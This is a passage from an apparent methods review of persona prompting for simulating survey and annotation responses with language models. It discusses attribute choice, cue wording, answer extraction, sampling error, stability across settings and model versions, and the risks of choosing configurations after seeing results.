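| Politeness, Llama | 0.349 | none | 0.239 |
| Politeness, DeepSeek | 0.244 | none | 0.119 |

All these values are low, partly because the raters disagreed with one another. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) found that the raters' agreement on a sample of the same toxicity data was only 0.13, on a related measure that also has a maximum of 1.

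Kamruzzaman and colleagues' detailed results are more mixed than their conclusion that agreement peaks at one to three attributes. Across 25 pairings of a model with a task, the best prompt had one to three attributes in 11, four or five in two, and none in 12. In two of the 11, the gain was only 0.003. The full set of attributes was never best, but it clearly beat the prompt without attributes in four pairings, including Qwen on toxicity.

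The comparison is also somewhat biased against the full set. Eight attributes make 28 pairs and 56 triples but only one full set, and the best of 28 noisy scores will usually beat a single score even if all the prompts are equally good. A researcher who copies a winning pair should therefore expect a smaller gain than the published one. The number of sets doesn't explain the whole pattern, because sets of four hardly ever won even though there are 70 of them, more than of any other size.

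Attributes may also have hurt so often because the prompts that stated them asked a different question. The prompt without attributes asked the model to rate the text, whereas the others asked how a certain kind of person would rate it. On politeness, Llama's kappa fell from 0.349 to 0.252 when the prompt stated the rater's race, and to between 0.237 and 0.282 with each of the other four attributes. Since the drop hardly depended on the attribute, much of it may have come from the change in the question. A prompt asking how "a person" would rate the text, with no attributes, could have tested this. Without that control, the study is better evidence about which attributes to prefer than about whether to state any.

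Longer descriptions sometimes work better. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Park and colleagues in which personas built from long interviews or detailed survey answers predicted people's responses much better than four demographic attributes did. It also cites Hwang and colleagues, who found that three past opinions close in meaning to the question worked as well as demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions together. The choice of attributes seems to matter more than their number.

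### Which attributes

The attributes that best predict people's own ratings may not be the best ones to put in a prompt. Kamruzzaman and colleagues ranked the attributes by how much each contributed to a statistical prediction of the human labels, and compared this ranking with how well each did alone in a prompt. The 25 rank correlations ran from −0.595 to 0.571, and none was statistically significant. With only five to nine attributes per task, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

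They suggest that an attribute helps when its signal is coherent, meaning that the groups within it react to words in similar ways. To measure this, they trained a classifier to predict the labels from the words in a text, with a separate weight for each word and group. The word "threat", for example, gets one weight for female raters and another for male raters. For each attribute, they took the 200 most influential words and correlated the groups' weights. On toxicity, the correlation was 0.250 for race and 0.208 for LGBTQ status. LGBTQ status also appears in all five of the best multi-attribute prompts for each of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. On sentiment, the correlation for gender was −0.633, and stating gender hardly helped any model.

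Kamruzzaman and colleagues' reasoning here is hard to follow. They argue that no single persona prompt can satisfy groups that react in opposite ways, but a persona prompt names only one group. Stating the gender ought to be especially useful if men and women read the same words differently and the model knows about the difference, and it ought to change nothing if they read them alike.

The score may also depend partly on the number of groups. The classifier has a common weight for each word, and a group's own weight is a departure from it. With only two groups, if one group's weight departs upward, the other's tends to depart downward. In the toxicity and sentiment data, the attributes with two main answers (gender, being a parent, being Hispanic) all have clearly negative scores, while no other attribute scores below −0.03.

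Coherence also doesn't yet predict results reliably enough to be a safe basis for choosing attributes. The importance of religion had a coherence score of about zero on toxicity, yet it was the best attribute for Gemma. On emotion, country and field of study were more coherent than age, but stating country cut Gemma's accuracy from 73 percent to 47 percent and stating field of study cut it to 42 percent, while stating age cut it only to 69 percent. Kamruzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that the emotion results don't fit, and they present coherence as a diagnostic, not a proven cause.

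A simpler rule has better support. Fröhling and colleagues took four general surveys from the United States and Germany and chose 20 questions from each. For each question, they tested six methods of selecting five of the respondents' other answers as persona attributes. One method picked the answers most strongly correlated with the answer to be predicted. Three others selected answers using a random forest (a standard statistical method for ranking predictors), by similarity in meaning, or by how much they varied between people. In the last two, the language model chose, either by picking five items from the whole list or by scoring each item separately. Six Llama and Qwen models then predicted the answers, and the researchers compared the predicted distribution for the whole sample with the real one.

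Plain correlation worked best, and both statistical methods that used the outcome data beat the model's own choices. The model's choices also varied between runs. When the smallest models repeatedly picked five items for the same question, their most frequent first choice came up in only about 15 percent of runs, compared with 57 percent for the largest Llama model.

Calculating a correlation requires people's answers to the question, and a researcher who already has them from the right population may not need a simulation. The researcher can instead calculate it with answers from an earlier wave of the survey, a small pilot or a similar question, as Fröhling and colleagues suggest.

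They also found that personas worked better on questions that divide people than on questions with a near-consensus. For instance, Americans split almost evenly on whether good manners are an especially important quality for children to learn, while few think a man is ever justified in beating his wife. Without a persona, results were better on the near-consensus questions, probably because a model's default answer tends to be the majority's. When almost everybody agrees, that answer is nearly right, and adding attributes can only make it less accurate. There were exceptions, mainly in one of the German surveys.

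Every persona in this study had five attributes, so the results don't show how many to use. The study also had no personas with randomly chosen attributes, which would have shown how much the selection contributed. It compared only whole distributions, so errors about individuals could cancel out. The attributes that correlate most strongly with the answer may even come from questions that nearly repeat the one being tested, in which case one attribute can determine the answer by itself.

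A reasonable procedure is to start with the two or three attributes most strongly correlated with the outcome in existing data, and to add another only if it brings the model's answers closer to human answers that weren't used to select the attributes. If the study is about age, the prompt must state the age, however weak its correlation. Each further attribute changes the comparison. If the prompt also states party, for example, the researcher is comparing old and young people of the same party, which may not be what she wanted to know.

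### Putting the attributes into words

Beck and colleagues showed early on that a model's predictions can depend on how the instruction is worded. They tested 17 models on seven collections of texts, rewording the instruction while keeping its meaning and the rater's profile the same. In the worst case, the open model OPT-IML changed 35 percent of its predictions on sentiment. OpenAI's InstructGPT changed 2 to 14 percent, depending on the data. When they removed the instruction and left only the profile and the text, up to 95 percent of OPT-IML's predictions changed. Predictions changed about as often when the prompts had no profile, so the persona wasn't the main cause.

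Beck and colleagues concluded that every such study needs a robustness check. Their experiment didn't show which parts of the wording matter, and it used models from the GPT-3 generation, which are long out of date. Later studies used newer models and tested the parts of the wording separately.

Lutz and colleagues combined each of the three role formats with three cues for race and gender, and wrote each of the nine resulting prompts in two phrasings. The cues were a plain description ("a Hispanic woman"), labelled fields ("a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'") and a title with a surname ("Ms. Garcia"). Of the 47 papers they had reviewed, 30 used "You are", 14 used "Think of" and four used the interview. Plain descriptions were the most common cue, and only four papers used names.

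One of their tests used 100 questions from Pew surveys. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the real group's. This is the average distance probability would have to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. Random answers gave a distance of 0.25. OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, did best. It averaged 0.14 when the prompt used "You are" and a plain description, and 0.12 when the same facts came up in an interview.

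The interview format improved the match modestly in four of the five models, by 0.006 to 0.019. One of the four was Gemma-3-27B, which did no better than random answers on average. The second phrasing never changed the average distance by more than 0.006. This can be consistent with the 35 percent in Beck and colleagues' results, because many single answers can change in opposite directions without much effect on an average over 100 questions.

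In the other tests, the models described themselves in character. Lutz and colleagues counted the words that were significantly more frequent for a group than for white or male personas, such as "heritage" or "resilience". Using names reduced the count in all five models, as did using the interview format. The wording also affected the language of the reply. OLMo-2-32B was asked in English to think of a Hispanic person and write that person's self-description. It wrote 98.8 percent of these self-descriptions in another language when the prompt used a plain description, and none in another language when the prompt used the interview format.

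A model given the name "Ms. Garcia" could write fewer stereotypes about Hispanic women by ignoring the name, so fewer stereotypes don't necessarily mean a better likeness. The survey results are consistent with this, since names improved the match in only one of the five models and made it worse in another. Models can also misread names, sometimes taking surnames common among Black Americans to be French. One model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris.

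For survey questions, an interview that states the facts explicitly is a good first choice, but some models drop the role. Gemma did so in every reply for certain groups, particularly nonbinary personas, so the researcher has to check for this by group. "You are" is shorter and makes a study easier to compare with earlier ones. "Think of" suits studies in which the model makes a prediction about somebody, though it did not consistently improve results in the survey test. Labelled fields matched the surveys about as well as plain descriptions, produced fewer of the marked words, and are easy to fill from a dataset with many columns. Names make most sense in studies of reactions to names, such as audits of hiring decisions.

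### When the cue changes the conclusion

Weeber and colleagues tested whether different cues lead to the same conclusions about groups. The attributes described the user rather than a role for the model to play. They gave seven models the user's age, gender or race in six ways. Four used either a name or an explicit statement, placed in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or in the user's message. The other two used an earlier conversation, written either by a real person from the group or by a language model. The models gave about 10.5 million answers to questions covering medical and legal advice, salaries, moral judgements and political writing.

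Overall, the results under any two cues were closely correlated, with coefficients between 0.91 and 0.96, but the conclusions about groups were very different. Across 24 combinations of a task and an attribute (age, gender or race), the groups differed significantly in only one when the cue was a name in the system prompt, in 20 when it was an explicit statement in the user's message, and in nine when it was a conversation written by real people. Another cue produced exactly the same differences between groups in only two of those nine. On two tasks, the difference between Black and white users reversed direction between conversation histories and explicit statements.

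The cues can correlate highly and still lead to conflicting conclusions because most of the variation in answers comes from the questions. Suppose a model recommends a salary of $300,000 for a surgeon and $30,000 for a cashier. Two cues will then give almost perfectly correlated recommendations even if one of them lowers women's recommended salaries by $3,000 and the other doesn't. A high correlation between cues is therefore no reason to trust a group difference found with one cue.

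An explicit statement may have a strong effect because it seems to signal that the attribute matters. Few people mention their race before asking about a cough, so someone who does presumably thinks it relevant. In role-play, the model is actually told to use the attributes, so the same numbers may not apply. However, Weeber and colleagues cite a role-play study by Giorgi and colleagues in which explicit descriptions also moved a model further towards a group's views than names did. Anyone claiming that a model distinguishes between two groups should test the claim with at least two cues, and say so if only one shows the difference.

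### Reading the answer

Suppose the 71-year-old persona must choose between five levels of worry about climate change. A researcher can read the model's probability for each option directly, run the prompt many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state how such people's answers would be distributed. These methods measure different things and can give different results.

Reading the probabilities takes the least compute, since one pass through the network gives the whole distribution with no sampling noise. Lutz and colleagues did this for the survey questions and checked it on OLMo-2-7B by also running each question 100 times. The average Wasserstein distance between the two sets of results was 0.034, so reading the probabilities was a sound substitute for repeated sampling on that model.

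A model's probability for an answer is not the share of people who would give it. Llama-3.3-70B gave a single option more than 0.999 of the probability in 88 percent of cases. That option was often the group's most common answer, but hardly any real group is so unanimous. Repeated runs wouldn't help, because at that probability fewer than one run in 1,000 would give a different answer.

The method is also hard to use with many closed models, because their providers reveal only some of the probabilities or none. The probability of an option with several words is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long or unusual label can get a low probability for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Results from different methods are difficult to compare. Beck and colleagues took the most likely label for open models such as OPT-IML, but used the generated text for InstructGPT. They found that the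 choice between these two models affected the labels more than the stated gender did, but some of that effect may come from how the answers were read.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, cause a deeper problem. If *x* is the prompt, *r* a piece of reasoning and *a* an answer, then

*P*(*a* | *x*) = Σ_r *P*(*r* | *x*) *P*(*a* | *x*, *r*).

Once the model's reasoning has concluded that a cautious woman of 71 would be somewhat worried, the probability of "somewhat worried" is close to 1. A researcher who measures the probability at that point gets *P*(*a* | *x*, *r*), which covers only one of the pieces of reasoning the model might have produced. To estimate *P*(*a* | *x*), she has to generate the reasoning many times, and she can then simply count the answers. The same is true of ordinary models if the prompt asks for an explanation before the answer, as Fröhling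 and colleagues' prompts did.

Counting repeated answers works with every model and records what a user would see, which is why Weeber and colleagues chose it, but the measured shares are noisy. If the true share of an answer is *p*, the standard error of its share in *n* runs is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For an answer with a true share of one half, that is 5 percentage points with 100 runs and 29 points with three. Weeber and colleagues took three answers per prompt, which is enough for averages over many questions but too few to learn much about one persona's answer to one question.

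Some runs also produce no usable answer. Weeber and colleagues excluded about 1 percent of responses on average, while Kamruzzaman and colleagues excluded refusals, which reached 4 percent for Llama on toxicity. Excluding such responses is harmless if they are spread evenly over the groups. But if a model mostly refuses to play one group, the remaining answers may not represent how it would have played that group, so the refusal rate belongs in the results for each group.

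The exact request can also affect how much the answers vary. Fröhling and colleagues asked for the described respondent's most likely answer. The correct reply to that request is the same in every run, so the answers in the sample can vary only because the descriptions differ. A prompt to answer as the person at least allows different answers in different runs.

The remaining method is to ask the model directly: "Of 100 women aged 71 who live in small towns, how many would choose each option?" This works with closed models and reasoning models. It can also show uncertainty that single answers hide, since a model that always answers "somewhat worried" in character may still estimate that only half of the group would. However, the model is now forecasting a group's answers, as in Gui and Toubia's expert prompt, rather than answering as a member of the group. That may be an advantage for someone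 who wants to estimate public opinion, but it doesn't show an auditor how the model plays old women. Separate forecasts also don't show how answers are related, for example whether the women who worry about the climate are the ones who support a fuel tax. And a stated distribution is the output of one run and may change in the next.

The order of the options can affect the result under any of these methods. Kamruzzaman and colleagues shuffled the options for every prompt because models often prefer labels near the start of a list. Lutz and colleagues kept one order to save computing time and acknowledge that this may have influenced their results. Shuffling spreads the preference over all the options, but it also puts a scale from "not at all" to "extremely" out of order, which no human respondent would see. It is better to present such a scale in ascending order in half of the runs and in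 descending order in the other half. A researcher who reads probabilities needs only one pass in each order and can average the two.

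## Repeating the run and varying the settings

Suppose a researcher asks a persona the same yes-or-no question 50 times with the same prompt, and it answers yes 30 times. Another 50 runs would probably give a slightly different number. The number would probably also change if the prompt were laid out differently, a long conversation came before the question, or the model were updated. A colleague who made other sensible choices might get a different result too. Repeating the run with the same settings reduces only the uncertainty from random sampling.

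### How far off 50 runs can be

A yes-rate of 0.6 from 50 runs has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 0.07. The difference between two personas' rates has a larger standard error because both rates are uncertain. If both are near 0.6, it is √2 × 0.07, or about 0.10, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.19 either way (1.96 standard errors). So if one persona answers yes in 60 percent of runs and the other in 45 percent, their underlying rates may be the same.

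Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many runs. With 200 runs per persona, the uncertainty is about 0.10 either way, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 740. Detecting a large difference takes far fewer runs. In the invented example of the women aged 24 and 71, with 100 runs each, the gap of 0.62 on the five-point scale is uncertain by about 0.20, so chance is a poor explanation for it. A researcher who compares two personas on 20 questions should still expect about one of the 20 intervals to exclude zero by chance.

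These intervals describe what the model would do if the same prompt ran forever, not what real women of 71 think.

### Using the same random numbers for both personas

A researcher who controls the program that draws the tokens can compare two personas more precisely without extra runs. One way to draw a token is the Gumbel-max trick. The program draws a random number *g*ᵢ for each token from a fixed distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the largest sum of score and random number:

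*Y* = argmaxᵢ (*u*ᵢ/τ + *g*ᵢ).

As before, *u*ᵢ is the token's score and τ the temperature. This rule picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a study that generates alternative versions of students' writing, records the random numbers, changes the model's input and replays the same numbers. To apply this method, called coupled sampling, to personas, the researcher would use one set of numbers for the first run of both women, a new set for the second run of both, and so on.

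Suppose two personas have true yes-rates of 0.6 and 0.5. With separate random numbers, the difference between the answers in a pair of runs has a variance of 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. With shared numbers and only two possible answers, the persona with the higher rate says yes whenever the other does. Both say yes in 50 percent of pairs, both say no in 40 percent, and they differ in 10 percent, so the variance is 0.10 − 0.10² = 0.09. With 50 pairs, sharing random numbers reduces the margin of error on the estimated difference in yes-rates from ±0.19 to ±0.08.

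Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, give the general rule. If *A* and *B* are the two results, then

Var(*A* − *B*, separate) = Var(*A* − *B*, shared) + 2 Cov(*A*, *B*),

where the covariance is the one under shared numbers. Sharing therefore helps whenever it makes the two results rise and fall together. They compared different models, not personas, and needed up to 75 percent fewer samples on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. In practice, it is enough to start both generations from the same random seed. The trick also has a useful property that *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) calls counterfactual stability: when the input changes, another token can replace the original one only if its odds relative to that token have risen.

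The saving from sharing random numbers between personas is untested and probably shrinks as answers get longer, because once two answers diverge, the same numbers apply to different sentences. For a one-token answer, reading the probabilities directly is better than sampling with shared numbers, where the model allows it. Sharing the numbers also changes any measure that depends on how runs are paired. In the example, the personas give different answers in 10 percent of pairs with shared numbers and in 50 percent with separate ones, although each persona's yes-rate is the same in both cases.

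### What more runs and temperature zero leave in place

Let σₛ be the standard deviation of the yes-rate between equally reasonable settings, and σᵣ the standard deviation of single answers within one setting. The average over *m* settings with *n* runs in each has a standard error of

√(σₛ²/*m* + σᵣ²/(*mn*)).

More runs in a single setting shrink only the second term. Suppose the yes-rate averages 0.6 over all reasonable settings and σₛ is 0.1. Fifty runs in one setting then estimate that average with a standard error of about 0.12, and 5,000 runs in the same setting reduce the error only to 0.10. Spreading 50 runs over ten settings, with five runs in each, reduces it to about 0.075. The formula treats the settings as a random sample, which is optimistic when a researcher picks them by hand, but spreading the runs is still better.

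The test should use the same settings for both personas. If a setting raises both yes-rates equally, its effect cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other, but an effect that is stronger for one persona does not cancel out.

At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs agree, or nearly so. The model's probabilities haven't changed, but the researcher sees less of them, which can hide a large difference between personas or exaggerate a small one. If the probability of yes is 0.95 for one persona and 0.55 for the other, the model answers yes for both every time. If the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, it always answers yes for one and no for the other. A different prompt format can also still change the answer.

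### Variation within a persona and between personas

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured how much answers vary between runs of the same persona and how much they vary between personas. Fifteen models played 100 personas and answered 30 questions from a standard questionnaire about moral values, using a scale from 0 to 5. Each model answered each question ten times per persona, in separate calls, at a temperature of 0.1.

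Let σ_pq be the standard deviation of persona *p*'s answers to question *q* over repeated runs. Robustness is *R* = 1/σ̄, where σ̄ is the average of σ_pq over all personas and questions. Susceptibility is the standard deviation of the 100 personas' average answers to a question, averaged over the questions. Robustness is a kind of stability, and susceptibility is sensitivity to the whole description. The table shows σ̄ instead of *R* so that both columns are in points on the answer scale.

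| Model | Variation within a persona (σ̄) | Variation between personas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

The most robust model was 33 times as robust as the least robust, while the most susceptible was only 1.6 times as susceptible as the least. The correlation between robustness and susceptibility was −0.03, so a model that answers consistently when a run is repeated may still vary its answers a lot or a little between personas. Robustness depended almost entirely on which company made the model, and Costa and colleagues infer that it comes mainly from the later stages of training. This is plausible, but companies also differ in many other ways.

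The low temperature makes the gap in robustness look dramatic, since *R* goes to infinity for every model as the temperature approaches zero. Costa and colleagues calculated results at other temperatures for five OpenAI models. Robustness fell quickly as the temperature rose, while susceptibility changed less. High robustness isn't always desirable in a simulated survey. At the low temperature, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made simulated people with the same description nearly identical.

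### The same personas in 48 settings

Unlike Costa and colleagues, who kept the prompt the same, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) varied it in *Persona Non Grata*. They gave five open models about 5,000 multiple-choice questions under 41 personas, including "a human" and no persona. They combined four ways of assigning the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1), for 48 settings. The questions have correct answers, so the study measures accuracy instead of opinions, but its measures of instability would work for other outcomes.

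Accuracy instability is the average difference in a persona's accuracy between two settings:

*I*_A = mean over *p* of [mean over pairs *s*, *s*′ of |Acc(*p*, *s*) − Acc(*p*, *s*′)|].

Outcome instability measures how much the ranking of the personas changes. The weight *w*(*s*) of a setting is the standard deviation of the 41 accuracies in it, so that a reshuffle among nearly equal personas counts for little:

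*I*_O = [mean over *p* of the weighted standard deviation of *p*'s rank] × [mean over *s* of *w*(*s*)].

Question instability concerns which questions a persona gets right. If *C*(*p*, *s*) is the set of questions that persona *p* answers correctly in setting *s*, then

*I*_Q = 1 − mean over *p* of |⋂ₛ *C*(*p*, *s*)| / |⋃ₛ *C*(*p*, *s*)|.

For example, a persona might get questions 1, 2 and 3 right in one setting and 2, 3 and 4 in another. Its accuracy is the same, but it gets only two of the four questions right both times, so *I*_Q is 0.5. All three measures are zero for a perfectly stable model. The table gives *I*_A in percentage points and *I*_Q as a percentage.

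| Model | Mean accuracy (%) | *I*_A | *I*_O | *I*_Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.1 | 3.7 | 18.8 | 99.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.7 | 6.6 | 14.3 | 98.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.8 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 52.8 |

The values in the last column are high partly because there are 48 settings. A question stays in the intersection only if the persona gets it right in every setting, so adding settings can raise *I*_Q but never lower it. When Guerra-Solano and Li used only 12 of the settings, the figure for Qwen2.5-14B was 32.1 instead of 52.8. Values of *I*_Q therefore aren't comparable between studies that used different numbers of settings, but *I*_A doesn't have this problem.

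When Guerra-Solano and Li varied one thing at a time, the question format generally caused the most instability and temperature the least. But the formats differed in more than phrasing, since two asked only for the answer and two also asked for an explanation. Reasoning before answering can change what a model concludes, and Guerra-Solano and Li think this explains why the largest model was slightly less stable than the 7B one.

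In the smallest models, much of the effect of question format came from answers that the scoring program couldn't read and counted as wrong. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, these made up 27 percent of answers under one format and 10 percent under another. Its accuracy ranged from 38 to 50 percent across the four formats, but only from 52 to 56 percent when unreadable answers were excluded. Guerra-Solano and Li say that reading errors don't explain the differences in performance, which is true for the larger models but, by their own figures, not for this one.

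They also compared a stable setting with an unstable one, and in every model the best and worst personas differed between the two. Two bias auditors using different settings could therefore name different groups as the one a model does worst when playing. Some of this reshuffling is unavoidable when 41 personas have similar accuracies. The settings differed in persona format, question format and temperature, so the comparison can't show which of these changed the ranking. Still, the change in ranking is a good reason not to publish a ranking of personas from a single setting.

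### Questionnaires and long conversations

Some studies find that personas describe themselves very consistently, and others find the opposite. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) used their PERSIST framework to test more than two dozen models on 71 personality statements, which the models rated from 1 to 5. In most experiments, the temperature was zero and the model could see its earlier answers. They put the statements in 250 different orders and, in a separate test, used 100 paraphrases of each. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the answers to a statement had a standard deviation above 0.3.

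At temperature zero, almost none of this variation can come from random draws. Changing the order of the statements changes which earlier answers come before each one, so the model is answering a different prompt. When the prompt left out the earlier answers, the order made no difference. In the tests with paraphrases, including them made answers more variable in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones.

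In tests by Tosato and colleagues, run at a temperature of 0.6 for most models, reasoning also tended to make the answers more variable, even though many models' confidence in each answer rose. Both can happen because the reasoning differs from run to run, and a model's confidence is high once it has reasoned its way to an answer.

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. Seven models played people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, or had no persona. Each model described a workday and filled in a 12-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three models that hadn't seen the persona description then rated the workday account. Over 50 runs of each combination of model, persona and prompt wording, self-reported scores averaged 1.2 for low, 18.5 for moderate and 29.0 for high symptom levels. The assigned persona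 accounted for 92 percent of the variance in self-reports, the model for 0.3 percent, the wording for 0.5 percent and unexplained variation for 6.8 percent.

The 92 percent partly reflects the choice of personas. Personas with almost no symptoms differ so much from personas with severe ones that any other source of variation looks small by comparison. Two personas that differ only in age would be much more alike, and the same amount of noise could hide the difference between them.

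The tiny share attributed to the wording is misleading too. When the prompt gave the symptoms as numerical ratings, the self-reported average was 15.1 for the moderate persona and 30.1 for the severe one, a gap of 15.0 points. When the prompt described them in words, the averages were 21.1 and 28.2, a gap of 7.1 points. The statistical model included a single shift for each wording, the same for all personas, so shifts in opposite directions largely cancelled out and the rest was counted as unexplained. A researcher comparing these two personas would have found the wording very important.

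In a second experiment, the models talked for 18 turns with a neutral partner that asked simple questions. Between turns 6 and 18, the severe persona's self-reported score barely changed (28.2 to 28.4), but the outside raters' score fell from 17.5 to 14.0. For the moderate persona, the raters' score fell from 13.2 to 10.8. The persona may have faded, or the conversation may have moved to subjects where symptoms show less. The raters may also judge longer texts differently, since they read the whole conversation so far each time.

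Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds at temperature zero. Some dialogues consisted of questions about the character, and others of ordinary requests such as recipes and travel plans. The researchers cut each dialogue off at ten points, from the very beginning to the end, and put the test questions there, so that they didn't have to generate a new dialogue for every question. The models drifted out of character as the dialogues grew longer, especially when carrying out ordinary requests, and their personality scores moved towards those of the same model with no persona. The longest dialogues filled less than three quarters of the models' context windows, so the persona description was still part of the input.

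These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In the ADHD study, the questionnaire covered characteristics that the prompt had described, so the model could copy much of its answer from the prompt as easily at turn 18 as at turn 6. Tosato and colleagues ran most of their tests on an ordinary assistant persona, whose description doesn't specify whether it "tends to be quiet". For the personality scores in the long dialogues, another model rated interviews, so these scores are more like the ADHD study's outside ratings, which fell, than its self-reports.

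The two questionnaire studies also found similar amounts of variation but describe them differently. A standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 7.5 percent of the scale's length. The severe ADHD persona's self-reports had a standard deviation of 2.59 on a scale of 36 points, or 7.2 percent. The comparison is rough because the first figure concerns single statements and the second a total over 12 items, pooled across models. Tosato and colleagues call this much variation substantial instability, while Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues call it high stability. Whether it is large depends on the difference the researcher hopes to detect and on how much real people vary.

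The task matters as well. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five models personas with a mood, an occupation, a personality or a political stance, ran each task five times, and classified the answers by the characteristic they expressed. Their measure is normalized entropy,

*H* = −Σₓ *P*(*x*) log *P*(*x*) / log *k*,

where *P*(*x*) is the share of answers expressing characteristic *x* and *k* is the number of possible characteristics. It is 0 if all the answers express the same one and 1 if they are evenly divided. An 80–20 split between happy and sad gives 0.72, so the measure rises steeply with the first few exceptions.

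The models were most consistent in surveys, essays and social media posts, and less consistent when answering single open questions, for example about taste in music. A second turn of conversation helped slightly. In both the one-turn and two-turn chats, the models expressed the assigned characteristics no more consistently than characteristics the prompt hadn't mentioned. However, the measure counts a neutral answer as inconsistent. A conservative who talks about jazz without revealing any politics isn't being inconsistent, so consistency fell in chat partly because the question gave the persona nothing to express.

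Asking each survey question in a separate call avoids both drift and order effects. A study may need a continuous conversation instead, because real respondents remember what they have just said. In that case, the researcher should vary the question order between runs and repeat a few early questions near the end.

### A new version of the model

A provider can replace a model while a study is in progress, and Bisbee and colleagues had already found that ChatGPT's answers changed with the date of the run. Costa and colleagues tested two successive versions of one model, DeepSeek V3 and V3.1. Variation between personas rose from 0.70 to 0.79, and variation within a persona fell from 0.31 to 0.25. When the model had no persona, its rating of the importance of purity, one of the five moral values in the questionnaire, fell from 2.55 to 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 5, while its rating of care for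 others stayed almost the same (4.57 and 4.50). One pair of versions isn't enough to tell how large such changes usually are, but somebody comparing simulated answers from two years could easily mistake a shift of more than a point for a change in public opinion.

It is better to request a dated version of the model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, where the provider offers one, and to record its name with the answers. More runs don't protect against a version change, because they all use whichever version is current. Runs should alternate between the two personas so that an update can't affect only one of them. A small set of fixed prompts, run at the start and end of the study, would reveal a large change. Once a provider withdraws a version, nobody can repeat the study exactly, so the raw answers are worth keeping.

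### The researcher's own choices

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested how much a result can depend on choices that a researcher might reasonably make. The human data came from 85 people who had completed two social psychology scales. One has six items on the belief that people get what they deserve, and the other compares gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Cummins simulated these people using 252 configurations, which combined nine models, several temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic information, and three ways of dividing the items between calls.

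| Criterion | Human data | Range over configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with real people's scores, belief in a just world | – | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| Rank correlation with real people's scores, gut feelings | – | −0.29 to 0.22 |
| Correlation between the two scales | 0.26 | −0.40 to 0.78 |

The most accurate estimate of the correlation between the scales, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, with full demographics and one item per call. Changing only the temperature gave correlations of 0.17 at 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Some of this variation is chance, which can move a correlation by about 0.2 with 85 simulated people, but chance can't account for the whole range. The correlation also varied across the 31 usable configurations at temperature 0, from −0.40 to 0.78.

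Configurations that did well on one criterion often did poorly on another. Those that ranked people better on belief in a just world tended to have slightly larger errors in the correlation between the scales, and a good match to the distribution of answers on one scale didn't predict a good match on the other. The criteria measure different things, so the best configuration depends on which criterion matters most to the researcher. Shuffling a perfect set of simulated answers among the personas would keep the distribution perfect but make the ranking random. Adding a point to every answer would make the distribution wrong without affecting the ranking or the correlation. Detailed demographics generally improved the ranking, but they could also push the correlation too high if a model made answers on both scales depend on the persona's politics. Cummins's data don't test that explanation.

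The human benchmark is uncertain. When Cummins split the 85 people into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulations' typical error was hardly worse, at 0.26. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the configurations disagree with one another than that most of them are wrong.

Cummins's second study re-examined work by Argyle and colleagues, in which GPT-3 had predicted one of a survey participant's answers from the others. Cummins tested whether the associations between survey items, such as church attendance and party, were as strong in the simulated data as in the human data. In the original simulation, the two sets of associations had a correlation of 0.72. Cummins used 500 of the participants and 66 configurations, of which 53 gave enough usable answers. Across those 53, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of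 0.58. Half of the configurations withheld party, ideology and some other answers from the prompt, so part of the spread reflects how much information the prompt gave about the person. But five of the ten best configurations were among those that withheld these answers.

GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5, with full information and a prompt in the form of a short profile, performed best of all. In the first study, the same model at the same temperature with full demographics was worse than about three quarters of the configurations at estimating the correlation between the scales. A configuration's success in a published study is therefore weak support for using it on a different question.

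### Running many configurations and reporting all of them

Choosing among configurations after seeing the results is risky even for an honest researcher. Suppose two personas don't differ, and the estimated difference from each configuration has a standard error of 0.10, as with 50 runs per persona. The largest of ten independent estimates will be about 0.15 on average, so a researcher who tries ten prompts and keeps the one that "works best" will usually find an apparent difference where none exists.

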